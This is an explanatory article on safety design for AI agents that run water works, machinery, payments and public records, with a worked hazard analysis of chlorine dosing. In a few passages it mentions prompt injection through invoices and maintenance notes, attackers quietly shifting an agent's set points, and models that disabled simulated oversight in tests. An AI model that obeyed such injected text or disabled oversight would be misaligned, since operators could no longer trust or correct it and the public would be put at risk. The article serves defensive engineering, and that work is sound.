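# Safety design for AI systems that act on infrastructure, machinery and financial assets

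## How an AI system's decision becomes an event in the world

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, accounts or equipment. Many agents handle only text and code. Others are connected to outside systems and can open a valve, change a setting on an electricity grid, pay an invoice or alter an entry in a public register. When one of these agents makes an error, a tank may overflow or money may leave an account. Safety design for these systems is the engineering work of keeping such errors from causing unacceptable outcomes. It draws on chemical engineering, machine safety and financial controls, fields that dealt with fallible controllers long before modern AI. One approach, which can be called "consequence-first design", begins with the unacceptable outcomes and works back from them to limits on what the system may do.

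The model inside an agent is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, unlike older software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. In many agents it is a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and can then write, translate or summarise, and produce commands that operate other software. Developers often refine models with reinforcement learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The choice of what to reward matters once the model runs equipment. If engineers reward a pump controller only for saving electricity, nothing in its training discourages it from letting a tank run dry.

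Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, counts industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as OT in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. AI is already used in OT, mostly in modest forms. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, small predictive models typically work close to the machinery, while language models typically work on the business side, sometimes on data exported from the plant. An agent that can send commands back into the plant is no longer separated from the machinery in this way.

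### One decision, followed round its loop

When a pump fills a tank, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level that the operators want, and works out a command. An actuator, here the pump's motor, carries out the command. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes and notes that loops can nest, with one loop supplying the set point for another. An AI agent can therefore command the motor directly, or it can change only the set point and leave the motor to a conventional controller.

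Suppose the tank is 5 metres high, the set point is 3 metres, and the pump raises the level by 5 centimetres a minute. While the tank is filling, the sensor sticks at 2.5 metres. The water reaches the set point ten minutes later and the motor should stop, but the controller keeps it running, which is the correct response to a reading of 2.5 metres. The tank overflows fifty minutes after the sensor sticks.

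A bank transfer follows a similar loop. The data feed consists of the company's ledger and an email with an invoice attached. A language model reads the invoice, matches it to an order and produces a payment instruction with an amount and an account number. The bank's software, which takes the place of the motor, changes two balances and returns a confirmation as feedback. If a fraudster has altered the account number on the invoice, every later step still works as designed. The confirmation correctly shows that the money left, but not whether the real supplier received it. An attacker can also hide instructions to the agent in the invoice, a technique known as prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues call it particularly difficult to defend against because it arrives in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

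The *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's manual for a method of hazard analysis, describes a generic loop that fits both cases. Besides the parts already named, the loop contains a "process model", the controller's stored picture of the thing it controls. For the pump, that picture is a level of 2.5 metres, and for the payment, it is the assumption that a certain account belongs to a certain supplier. Trouble can start when the picture stops matching reality, when feedback is late or missing, or when something downstream fails to execute a correct command. Several of these causes lie outside the AI model, so a better AI model would not remove them. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that an AI system in machinery can function as intended and still produce a bad outcome in conditions that its designers did not cover.

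The two loops differ in how much time they leave to catch an error. The tank loop leaves fifty minutes in which somebody might look at the tank. The transfer changes the balances as soon as the bank executes it, so correcting an error means getting the money back from whoever now holds it.

### Losses, hazards and safe states

In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as death, a blackout or an emptied account. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. When the tank overflows and ruins the electrical room on the floor below, the hazard is the water above the rim and the loss is the ruined room. The *STPA Handbook* separates the two because designers control only some of the conditions that turn a hazard into a loss. In its example, engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind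 and may have no say over where the nearest city is, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. In the payment loop, the hazard is an instruction ready for execution that names an account nobody has checked, and whether it leads to a loss depends on who owns the account.

Industries define "hazard" and "harm" differently. The machinery standard ISO 12100, quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. That definition excludes financial losses such as an emptied bank account. For systems that also handle money and official records, the definition of harm must extend to damage to people's finances, property and legal position.

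Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, a definition taken from the international safety guides. Combining them need not mean multiplying them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $500,000 both have an expected loss of fifty cents, but a small firm could easily absorb the first loss and might not survive the second.

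A safe state is a condition the system can enter and remain in without causing a loss. Stopping is usually the right safe state for a pump that fills a tank, but it may be the worst choice for a pump that cools a reactor. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?*, a page for control engineers, points out that some processes are safe only while they keep running, and that others have to pass through several intermediate states before they reach a safe one. Payments have the same problem in a milder form, since holding a doubtful transfer for an hour rarely hurts anyone but holding a month's wages does.

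### From advising to acting directly

A system's authority is what it is permitted and technically able to change. This is distinct from its capability, which is how well it can predict, plan or operate tools. Authority ranges from giving advice to acting directly, and the two loops differ at each level.

| Authority | Pump | Bank transfer | What stands between an error and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
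| Advising | Suggests a lower tank level | Flags an invoice as due | A person who has to decide and then act |
| Recommending for approval | Prepares a new set point for the operator to confirm | Prepares a payment for a clerk to release | A person who has to accept or refuse |
| Changing targets within limits | Moves the set point between 2 and 4 metres | Adjusts a daily payment budget under a fixed ceiling | The limits, and the conventional software below |
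| Acting directly | Switches the motor on and off | Releases the payment | Whatever protection exists outside the agent |

In the last column, each row has one fewer stage than the row above between a wrong output and its effect in the world. Each lost stage removes a chance to notice the error, and usually some time as well. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with "active" AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The third row shows why the limits on an agent's permission matter as much as the permission itself. If the agent in the tank example could set any target and chose 5.5 metres for a 5-metre tank, the conventional controller would never reach its set point and would keep pumping.

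Published scales divide the range differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five levels, from observing only, through proposing and acting after approval, to acting alone within set limits. The top level adds the right to delegate limited authority to subordinate agents, which makes it harder to say whose limits apply. The table leaves out this right. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. They also separate two things that a single scale combines: how far an agent works without its user, and how much its tools let it do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator is high on the first and low on the second. A designer can reduce either one without reducing the other. For example, a payment agent can work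 unattended if it can pay only three known suppliers.

An organisation can also give a system less authority than it could technically use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil does this. The company rates what an agent can do, then separately decides what it may do, with the rating as an upper limit. One of its systems helps engineers in oil and gas fields work through about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. The company judged this system capable of completing tasks under supervision but only lets it give advice, because physical actions in the fields are largely irreversible (nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down the well) and there is no outside record to check the system's answers against.

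Advice is safer than action, but it can still do harm. Zheng and colleagues note that an advisory agent "can indirectly degrade human decisions". The mechanism is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system without checking its output carefully enough. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that operators who lean on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand. They also warn that language models can make up plausible but false answers, and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

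The ExxonMobil case shows how much depends on the human reviewer. Zheng and colleagues argue that a reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation. But twenty thousand reports a year is about eighty per working day, and the system is meant to spare engineers some of that reading. An engineer who has not read the underlying report has little basis for spotting a flaw. The company puts software checks between the model and the engineer. These help with errors that a rule or a physics calculation can expose, but help less when the model has misread a sentence.

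### The actor and the consequence

This raises the questions of how developers can make the model behave well and how engineers can keep the outcome tolerable when it does not. Most AI safety research has addressed the first. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, addresses the second in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026), which distinguishes the actor from the consequence. AI safety examines the actor, in this case the model, and whether it is reliable, hard to misuse and aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human intentions. Process safety, which developed around chemical plants and refineries, examines whether a disturbance can grow into a fire, an explosion or a toxic release.

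Koelemij mainly argues that an operator's slip, a software defect, a tampered optimiser and an AI agent's decision can all set off the same runaway reaction, and that the escalation may then be identical. Process safety engineers therefore assume that every actor will be wrong at some time, and work out what would happen next. Koelemij also considers deliberate manipulation. An attacker who corrupts an agent's data or objective need not cause a visible failure. The agent may keep working and shift set points by amounts that each look reasonable, until little safety margin remains. The last safeguards must therefore be outside the agent's control.

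Koelemij then makes the essay's boldest claim: "Capability Does Not Create Risk. Authority Does." A system that understands a reactor perfectly but can only write about it threatens the reactor less than a mediocre system with access to the controls. The claim has a good deal of merit. A float switch, which starts and stops a pump as the water level changes, has almost no capability but complete authority over the motor, and a jammed one can flood the building.

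This slogan is too strong, though, and a few lines later Koelemij writes more carefully that risk emerges when capability combines with authority. A system that only gives advice can create risk without any formal authority, and more persuasive advice may create more. Capability can also extend a system's authority beyond what anyone granted. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models, instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. If a model can switch off a limit, that limit does not bound its authority, even if it is written in the permissions file. The slogan is best read as advice to examine authority first, because an owner can usually list what an agent has access to but can seldom predict everything it might work out how to do.

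Defenders of work on model behaviour can fairly reply that a well-behaved model needs the safeguards less often. Koelemij writes that current AI safety "is not wrong", only insufficient once a system has operational authority. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that techniques for improving reliability reduce failure rates, but that none could yet ensure the reliability that critical domains require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends work on both systems safety and better evaluations of agents.

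A hypothetical example shows how better training and independent limits work together. Suppose a model issues twenty dangerous commands a year and an independent limit blocks 99% of them. On average, one gets through every five years. If better training cuts the twenty commands to two, one gets through every fifty years. Without the limit, the improved model would still cause two dangerous events a year. Better training also helps in cases for which nobody thought to write a limit. These estimates hold only if the limit is no more likely to fail when the model errs than at other times. If the model and the pump's cut-off both rely on the same level sensor and it sticks, neither stops the pump and the tank overflows.

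## Harms grouped by what the action changes

Engineers need to know which harms to prevent before they can limit what an agent does. The same damage can have many causes, so it helps to sort harms by what the action changes. Most of the equipment, accounts and records an agent can reach fall into four categories: critical infrastructure, industrial machinery, financial assets and institutional processes.

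### The four categories

Critical infrastructure consists of the networks that deliver services the public depends on, such as electricity, water, gas, transport and communications. An agent could cut off a service by opening the wrong circuit breaker or shutting a water main, or make it unsafe by lowering the dose of disinfectant in drinking water. Later effects depend on who was relying on the service. In a power cut, a hospital switches to its generators and a cold store may lose its stock. If one power line is disconnected, its current may also shift to other lines and overload them. Customers bear most of the harm, and many have no other supplier.

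Industrial machinery is equipment that moves, heats or pressurises something on a particular site. Typical harmful actions are starting a press while a technician is reaching into it, heating a reactor beyond what the vessel can withstand, and switching off a cooling pump. The immediate effect is an injury, a fire or a toxic release. Lost production, medical costs and contaminated land can follow. Workers usually suffer first, and neighbours suffer too if the release spreads beyond the site.

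An agent that handles financial assets can pay the wrong account, place an order a hundred times too large or sell at a bad price. These mistakes immediately change who owns what. Unlike a fire, a mistaken payment destroys nothing, so the recipient gains what the victim loses and may resist giving it back. The victim may later miss a payroll or become insolvent, which passes the loss on to employees and creditors. Other traders may also react to the price a mistaken trade produces.

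Institutional processes are the decisions and records an organisation uses to determine people's rights and status. An agent may reject a valid benefit claim, record a tax debt that does not exist or mark a living person as dead. At first only a database entry changes, and the harm comes when a bank, a landlord or another government office acts on it. The person named in the record bears nearly all of the harm and often has to prove that the record is wrong.

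A harmful entry can look just like a harmless one. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites as a person would, paired nearly identical tasks in which a recorded fact about the person concerned determined whether confirming a form would do harm. When asked, the models stated this fact correctly in 84–95% of tasks. But in the harmful cases, they answered that the agent should stop only 29–45% of the time when the fact was on the site record in front of them, and 2–14% of the time when it came from an email several screens earlier.

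### Failing to act, or acting too late

An agent can also cause a loss by doing nothing. If an agent watching the tank from the earlier example does not stop the pump within fifty minutes, the tank overflows. Other agents might fail to reduce demand when a grid runs short of power, halt a conveyor, cancel a fraudulent payment before the bank executes it, or process an application before the deadline. A correct action taken too late does little good, so the description of the harm should include the time available to act.

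Software that checks each action against a list of forbidden ones cannot catch these failures, because an agent that does nothing takes no forbidden action. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) introduced a test of whether AI models can identify the duties an agent still has to carry out. Fourteen models struggled to produce accurate and complete lists of these duties.

Some of these duties arise from the agent's own earlier actions. *AgentDoG2* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a classification of the ways agents fail and do harm, includes an agent that creates a temporary link to share a file and never revokes it after finishing its task. The equivalent in a factory is an agent that silences an alarm for maintenance and does not switch it back on.

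### Six properties of a harm

Designers need to know more than the category of harm to set a limit, since a bank transfer can be trivial or ruinous. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its 2026 framework for companies that deploy agents, lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and the agent's autonomy among the factors that determine risk. Six properties of the harm itself matter for design: severity, reversibility, speed, spread, detectability, and whether the harmed person agreed to the risk.

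Severity is how bad the outcome is for the people who bear it. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, separates the harm in an action's direct output from its scale, so a leaked password is equally sensitive whether it reaches one person or a thousand. The severity of a financial loss can depend on who bears it. Losing $500 is a nuisance to most companies but may leave a poor household unable to pay its rent.

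Reversibility is how completely, how quickly and at what cost people can undo an action's effects. Published ratings of financial actions seem to differ because some classify the transfer and others the resulting loss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and marks moving funds as irreversible. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, rank financial harm as the most reversible of eleven kinds, because compensation, insurance or a new job can usually repair it. *AURA-Eval* similarly distinguishes restoring data from undoing real-world consequences. When a benefit is wrongly stopped, the action can be easier to undo than the harm. A clerk can correct the record in a minute, but a claimant who was evicted in the meantime does not get the flat back.

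Reversibility also depends on the equipment around the agent and the cost of a remedy. Deleting a file is irreversible if the storage system keeps no earlier versions, as *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) notes. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats reversibility as a "declared recovery contract", in which the organisation has to supply the backups and recovery commands that a claim of reversibility relies on. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no remedy exists or the remedy is prohibitively expensive, so the same action may be irreversible for a household but not for a bank.

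Speed is the time between the action and the harm. It matters only relative to the time people need to notice and respond. An hour is plenty in a staffed control room but too short at a pumping station two hours' drive from the nearest engineer.

Spread is how far the harm extends. *AURA-Eval* distinguishes the number of things an action affects directly from the number of others that depend on them, so deleting one file can count as narrow in the first sense and wide in the second. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also distinguishes harms by whether they reach people outside the activity, whether small failures reinforce one another, and whether the first effects cause further ones. Repetition can also spread harm, and Khan and Prithula point out that minor harms become severe when a system repeats them across a population.

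Detectability is how soon the organisation that runs the agent would find out about a harm. A blackout is obvious immediately, but a false entry in a debt register may go unnoticed until the person it names applies for a loan, and by then the agent may have made thousands like it.

The last property is consent. An investor who switches on a trading agent has accepted some chance of losing money, while a family living next to a chemical plant has not accepted the plant's use of an agent. Consent requires that people know about the risk and can refuse it. Benefit claimants, for example, usually cannot avoid an agent by taking their claim to another office. Consent affects who may set the limit on a risk, although it does not make the harm smaller. Investors can decide how much of their own money to risk, but a plant's owner cannot decide for the neighbours how much danger they should accept.

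### One action from each category

The scores below run from 1 (least worrying) to 3 (most worrying). They are illustrative, and an organisation would have to score its own actions under its own conditions.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Speed | Spread | Detectability | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meaning of 1* | Easy to bear | Undone within hours | Harm after days or weeks | One person, machine or account | Noticed at once | Knowingly accepted |
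| *Meaning of 3* | Death, disability or ruin | Cannot be undone | Harm within seconds | Keeps growing or repeats across a population | Known only from complaints | Not accepted |
| Infrastructure: cuts power to 10,000 homes for half an hour | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Machinery: starts a press on a technician's hand | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance: pays $40,000 of its owner's money to a fraudster | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
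| Institutions: wrongly stops a benefit, under a rule that applies to many claims | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The harms from the press and the benefit error are almost opposite in kind, so they need different protection. Checking a sample of benefit decisions each week could catch the error before most claimants miss a payment, but it would not protect the technician. A guard that blocks the press while someone is reaching in protects the technician, but a wrongly stopped benefit has no such obvious physical sign to trigger a block.

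### When the smaller action needs the tighter limit

Suppose an agent moves $2 million into the wrong one of its owner's accounts, and staff move it back the next morning. At 5% interest a year, the mistake costs at most about $274. The same agent then pays $20,000 to a fraudster, and nobody recovers the money. The second transfer is a hundredth of the size and costs about 73 times as much. If the two errors are equally likely, a limit based only on the amount would guard against the wrong one. (The comparison changes if wages were due from the first account that night, because an action is reversible only for as long as the reversal comes in time.)

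*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, argues that irreversible actions deserve more care than their expected value suggests. It draws on the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who in 1994 analysed an irreversible decision as a kind of financial option. Acting now gives up the option to wait and learn more, which has value.

Suppose an agent estimates a 90% chance that a batch of chemicals has spoiled. Draining a spoiled batch frees the tank, which is worth $1,000, but draining a good batch destroys $5,000 of product. A $50 laboratory test would show by tomorrow whether the batch has spoiled.

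- Draining now is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $400 on average.
- Testing first is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $50 = $850, if the delay costs nothing else.
- Pumping the batch into a spare tank now, from which staff can return it for $100, is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $100 = $890.

If draining the batch is irreversible, testing it first has more than twice the expected value of draining it immediately, but an agent that considers only whether draining has a positive expected value will drain it anyway. If draining is reversible, doing it immediately is the best choice.

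*Metis AI* also claims that software built to maximise expected value will "systematically underweight" the value of waiting. That is too strong, because the calculation undervalues waiting only when it leaves out the option to test. Waiting is also not always safe, since a day's delay may be the irreversible step if the batch is slowly heating up.

### Published classifications

None of the four published classifications of AI harm compared here groups harms by what the action changes. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built *AgentDoG* (January 2026) because earlier lists mixed causes with effects, for example by putting prompt injection next to unauthorised access. *AgentDoG* labels each failure on three separate axes: where the risk came from (8 sources), how the agent went wrong (14 failure modes) and what harm resulted (10 kinds). The harms include financial loss, physical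 injury, disrupted public services and unfair allocation, so they cover all four categories used in this section.

The laboratory tested whether AI models could apply the labels to ATBench, a set of 500 synthetic step-by-step records of agents at work, half of them unsafe. General-purpose models picked the right harm for 31–38% of the unsafe records, and models trained on the classification did so for 58–59%, so the labels are learnable to a degree. The test cannot establish that the list of harms is complete, because the researchers generated the records from the classification itself and were unlikely to include a harm it had missed.

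*AgentDoG2* followed in November. It keeps the three axes, which now have 18, 21 and 11 entries, and bases the harm axis only on consequences. Annotators may label financial harm only if the record contains evidence of it, such as a verifiable loss, an improper transfer or a binding liability. A blocked payment does not count, and dangerous advice alone does not count as physical harm. The new eleventh category covers breaches of legal duties and destroyed audit trails.

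Human reviewers checked 1,000 much longer records and kept the original harm label in 95.8% of them. This is encouraging, but confirming an existing label is easier than choosing the same one independently. The best AI model tested chose the right harm for only 51% of the unsafe records, which is a reason not to let a model decide alone what kind of harm an action could cause.

The evidence rule suits counting harms that have happened, but designers also have to deal with near misses and with accidents that haven't happened yet. *AgentDoG2* records potential harm, but as a separate status outside its main harm score. Neither version's harm labels grade severity, so a $5 loss and a $5 million loss get the same label. Both versions also work from text, which the later one lists as a limitation.

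*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) classifies harms by victim instead. Its eight categories, drawn from reported incidents and known patterns, cover harm to the organisation that deploys the agent, such as leaked passwords, destroyed data and unauthorised commitments. On two public benchmarks, Zhang and Jiang's safety filter caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, which covers crimes such as fraud and hacking, but only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, where hidden instructions lead an agent to send money or leak data. A general language model with no special preparation caught 16 of the 27. Zhang and Jiang conclude that harm to owners is not inherently harder to recognise, and that their filter failed on AgentDojo because its fixed rules matched the tools in AgentHarm. They also wrote a 450-scenario benchmark, but one author labelled all of it after they had tuned the filter, and they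 present the results as diagnostic only.

The classification counts an outcome as harm only if it leaves the owner worse off and at least one of the agent's actions contributed to it. It deliberately excludes harm to anyone else. If a benefits office's agent wrongly cuts off a thousand claimants, the office saves money, so by this definition it may suffer no harm until the claimants appeal. The definition also excludes harm from inaction, such as when an agent does nothing while a tank overflows.

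Khan and Prithula's classification is the broadest, with more than 66 harms in eleven groups, from failures of water and energy systems to wrongful legal decisions. They checked that each group counts as wrong under eleven ethical theories, that no two groups could be merged without losing a moral distinction, and that the list could accommodate more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents. They also tried it on harms from 16 works of science fiction. They don't report testing whether different people would classify the same incident the same way. Their reversibility ranking covers whole groups, which makes it too coarse for setting limits. It treats damage to physical infrastructure as less reversible than bodily harm, although bodily harm can include death and a damaged bridge can be rebuilt.

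### Overlapping categories and hidden judgements

One objection to any such scheme is that an action can belong to several categories at once. If an electricity company's agent wrongly disconnects a household for an unpaid bill, it has changed a network, an account and an official record. Even careful authors have trouble keeping categories separate. *AgentDoG* describes unauthorised access as a consequence in its introduction and as a kind of behaviour in the next section. *AgentDoG2* assigns each record one primary harm, based on what the action directly affected, but its worked examples often have two or three harm codes. Zhang and Jiang accept that an incident may span several of their categories.

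Someone counting incidents needs one label for each to avoid counting twice, but a designer can enter the disconnection under all three headings and apply the strictest limit that any of them requires. Harms that combine across several actions are harder to handle. An agent may copy confidential data to an outsider and then delete the original, which is worse than either step alone. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves the top level of its severity scale for escalating sequences of this kind. A designer has to score likely sequences as well as single actions.

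A deeper objection is that severity scores present moral choices as measurements. In the table above, the rows add up to 14 for the stopped benefit, 13 for the press, 12 for the power cut and 11 for the payment, so the benefit appears worst. If severity and reversibility count double, the press comes first with 19 and the benefit second with 18. The facts are the same in both rankings, and the new order comes entirely from an opinion about how much a crushed hand matters compared with many people's lost income.

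Khan and Prithula acknowledge that any classification of harm "implicitly embeds value judgments", and they consult eleven ethical theories so that the result does not depend on any single one. But they had to choose the theories and rate how wrong each harm is under each theory. They then report statistical tests on those ratings. The figures match a test of whether the average rating differs from zero, which shows only that the average rating of the harm is not morally neutral.

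A company judges which harms are acceptable even if it never scores them. If it lets its agent pay up to $20,000 without approval, it has decided that it can accept losses of that size, whether or not anyone wrote down why. Scoring each property separately, with a reason for each score, at least lets other people dispute those decisions. Those able to dispute them should include the people who would bear the harm, particularly if they never agreed to the risk.

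A classification of harms is most useful as a checklist. Khan and Prithula give the example of a university that uses AI to grade essays. A standard review would examine data quality, bias and security, but a reviewer who went through their list would also consider students' loss of control and the stress of marks that nobody can explain. A checklist can also expose gaps in testing. Zhang and Jiang's filter had a perfect detection score until they tried it on a different kind of harm, and a team that had tested against every category would have found the weakness earlier. Developers still need to analyze each plant or payment system to learn how it could cause any of the harms on the list.

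## Working back from a loss to limits on actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause a loss and what conditions would prevent it. Older methods such as fault trees trace an accident back to a part that broke. STPA also covers accidents in which every part worked as designed but their interaction caused harm, as when a bank's software correctly executes a payment to a fraudster's account. AI agents can easily cause accidents of this kind.

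The *STPA Handbook* divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, map who controls what, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out why those commands might occur. They turn the results into safety constraints, which are conditions that the system's actions must satisfy. The example used here is an AI agent that sets the chlorine dose at a small, imaginary water works, with illustrative chlorine limits.

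### Losses and hazards at the works

The works takes in 50 cubic metres of river water an hour by day and 10 at night. A dosing pump adds chlorine solution, and the water passes through a 50-cubic-metre tank, which gives the chlorine time to kill germs. An analyser at the tank's outlet measures how much chlorine is left. The water then flows to a reservoir that holds enough water to supply the town for six hours during the day.

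Organic matter in the river uses up some of the chlorine, so the right dose changes with the weather. Every five minutes the agent reads the flow, the analyser, the weather forecast and the staff's maintenance notes. It can then send a new dose setting to a conventional controller, which runs the pump.

The losses to prevent are illness or death, a town without water, and a polluted river. Four hazards could lead to them:

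- **H1:** Water leaves the works with more than 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L).
- **H2:** Water leaves the works with less than 0.3 mg/L.
- **H3:** Chlorine solution or gas escapes.
- **H4:** The works cannot refill the reservoir.

None of these hazards names a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* warns that analysts who list "pump failure" as a hazard tend to overlook other routes to the same dangerous state. It also recommends keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

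Past accidents are a useful check on such a list. *Analysis of industrial accidents related to the operation of chlorine management systems* (Křivánek, Trávníček and Kotek, 2026) reviews 15 incidents at water treatment plants between 2005 and 2025, and attributes nine to technical failures and six to human error. In Birmingham, Alabama, staff accidentally mixed two treatment chemicals in 2019, and the toxic cloud put 55 people in hospital. At Loc-Eguiner in France, a failed dosing pump leaked 800 litres of chlorine solution in 2010, killing at least six tonnes of fish.

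Only one of the 15 incidents began with a wrong dose setting. At Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021, an operator set the dose of sodium hydroxide 100 times too high, but nobody was hurt. Investigators first suspected a cyberattack, then ruled it out. Wrong doses may be more common than this suggests, because the review mainly looked for chlorine releases. Still, the incidents show that H3 depends heavily on valves, storage and deliveries, which the dosing agent has no reason to control.

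### Who controls what

The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. At the works, each controller has authority over the one below it.

| Controller | What it can change | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The agent's limits, staffing | Weekly reports |
| Operator on call | The agent's settings, including switching it off | The agent's dashboard and alarms |
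| AI agent | The chlorine dose | Flow, analyser, forecast, maintenance notes |
| Dosing controller | The pump's speed | The agent's commands, flow |

The map shows that the operator sees the chlorine level only on the agent's dashboard, so if the agent misreports the analyser's reading, the operator is misled too. Sending the reading directly from the analyser to the operator's phone would fix this. The map also shows that the dosing controller receives no chlorine reading, so it will carry out a harmful dose just as it would a correct one.

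The map shows who has authority, but authority does not guarantee that commands are followed, so analysts still have to consider commands that never arrive or that the recipient ignores.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

The next step in STPA is to look for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not provide it, provides it when it is harmful, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long. The table covers three commands the agent might have. A "boost" is a temporary high dose that disinfects the tank after a repair.

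| Command | Not provided | Provided when harmful | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the dose | Leaves the dose unchanged when heavy rain washes organic matter into the river (H2) | Raises the dose when the water already contains nearly 2 mg/L (H1) | Raises the dose again before the last increase has reached the analyser (H1) | Does not apply, because each change is a single command |
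| Pause dosing | Keeps dosing after the river pump stops, so chlorine builds up in still water (H1) | Pauses during normal flow (H2) | Pauses for maintenance before staff have stopped the flow (H2) | Stays paused after the flow restarts (H2) |
| Run a boost | Runs no boost after a repair has let dirt into the tank (H5) | Boosts while the tank is supplying the town (H1) | Starts after a repair, but before staff have shut the outlet (H1) | Ends before the chlorine has killed the germs (H5), or continues after staff reopen the outlet (H1) |

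Two entries in the last row match none of the original hazards. Water from a dirty tank can carry germs even if its chlorine level is within limits. According to the *STPA Handbook*, an unsafe command with no matching hazard may mean that the analysts missed a hazard. The list therefore needs a fifth hazard, **H5**: contaminated water leaves the tank for the town.

A command can also be harmful because of its size. A dose of 13 mg/L instead of 1.3 mg/L belongs in the category of commands provided when harmful, as does the hundredfold error at Oldsmar.

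The *STPA Handbook* calls the four types "provably complete". That guarantee covers only the ways a listed command can go wrong, not whether the analysts have listed every command or thought of every situation. An analyst who forgot about boosts would fill in every cell of a two-row table and still miss H5.

### Why the agent might do it

The last step is to find causes. The third entry in the first row, raising the dose again too early, can happen without a broken part or an attacker. Suppose a dose of 1.0 mg/L normally leaves 0.5 mg/L in the water at the outlet. After heavy rain, the river water uses up 0.8 mg/L, and the reading falls to 0.2 mg/L. The agent adds 0.2 mg/L to the dose and checks again five minutes later.

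That one increase is enough to bring the reading to 0.4. But the water takes an hour to pass through the tank, so the analyser still reads 0.2, and the agent adds another 0.2 mg/L. By the time the first corrected water reaches the analyser, the agent has made twelve increases and the dose is 3.4 mg/L. About an hour later, water with 2.6 mg/L leaves for the town. Each increase looked reasonable, and a more accurate analyser would not have prevented the overdose.

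Analysts would also consider an analyser that has run out of reagent, a maintenance note that the agent misunderstands, and a correct command that fails because air has blocked the dosing pump. To cover security, the *STPA Handbook* adds the question of how an adversary could bring about each of these causes. For example, an attacker might plant a false instruction in the maintenance notes.

### From causes to constraints

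Analysts write a constraint by inverting an unsafe command. "The agent raises the dose again before the last increase has reached the analyser" becomes "the agent must not raise the dose again until the last increase has reached the analyser". Engineers then choose something outside the agent to enforce it. Five constraints would cover most of the table:

1. **The dose never exceeds 2 mg/L.** The dosing controller rejects any higher figure.
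2. **At least 50 cubic metres of water must pass between increases.** The dosing controller counts the water with the flow meter. A one-hour timer would work by day, but at night the water takes five hours to pass through the tank.
3. **The pump doses only when water is flowing.** A flow switch cuts the pump's power when the flow stops.
4. **The agent cannot run a boost.** Engineers leave this command out of its software, and staff run boosts by hand with a separate pump.
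5. **No water outside 0.3 to 2 mg/L reaches the town.** A second analyser, with no connection to the agent, operates a valve that diverts such water to a waste pond.

The first constraint prevents an overdose as long as the pump delivers the dose the controller sets, because the water cannot contain more chlorine than the pump puts in. A minimum dose could not prevent an underdose, because the river water uses up a varying amount of chlorine. The works therefore needs the second analyser. Diverting the water is safe only while the reservoir lasts, so by day somebody has to fix the problem within six hours or H4 follows.

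The fourth constraint removes a row from the agent's table. The risk of a forgotten boost moves to the staff, who now need a procedure for it.

Most evidence that STPA finds real flaws comes from conventional systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, analysed the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a large benefit for the effort, but the judgement was made with hindsight, and the study did not involve an AI agent.

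### Starting with an attacker already inside

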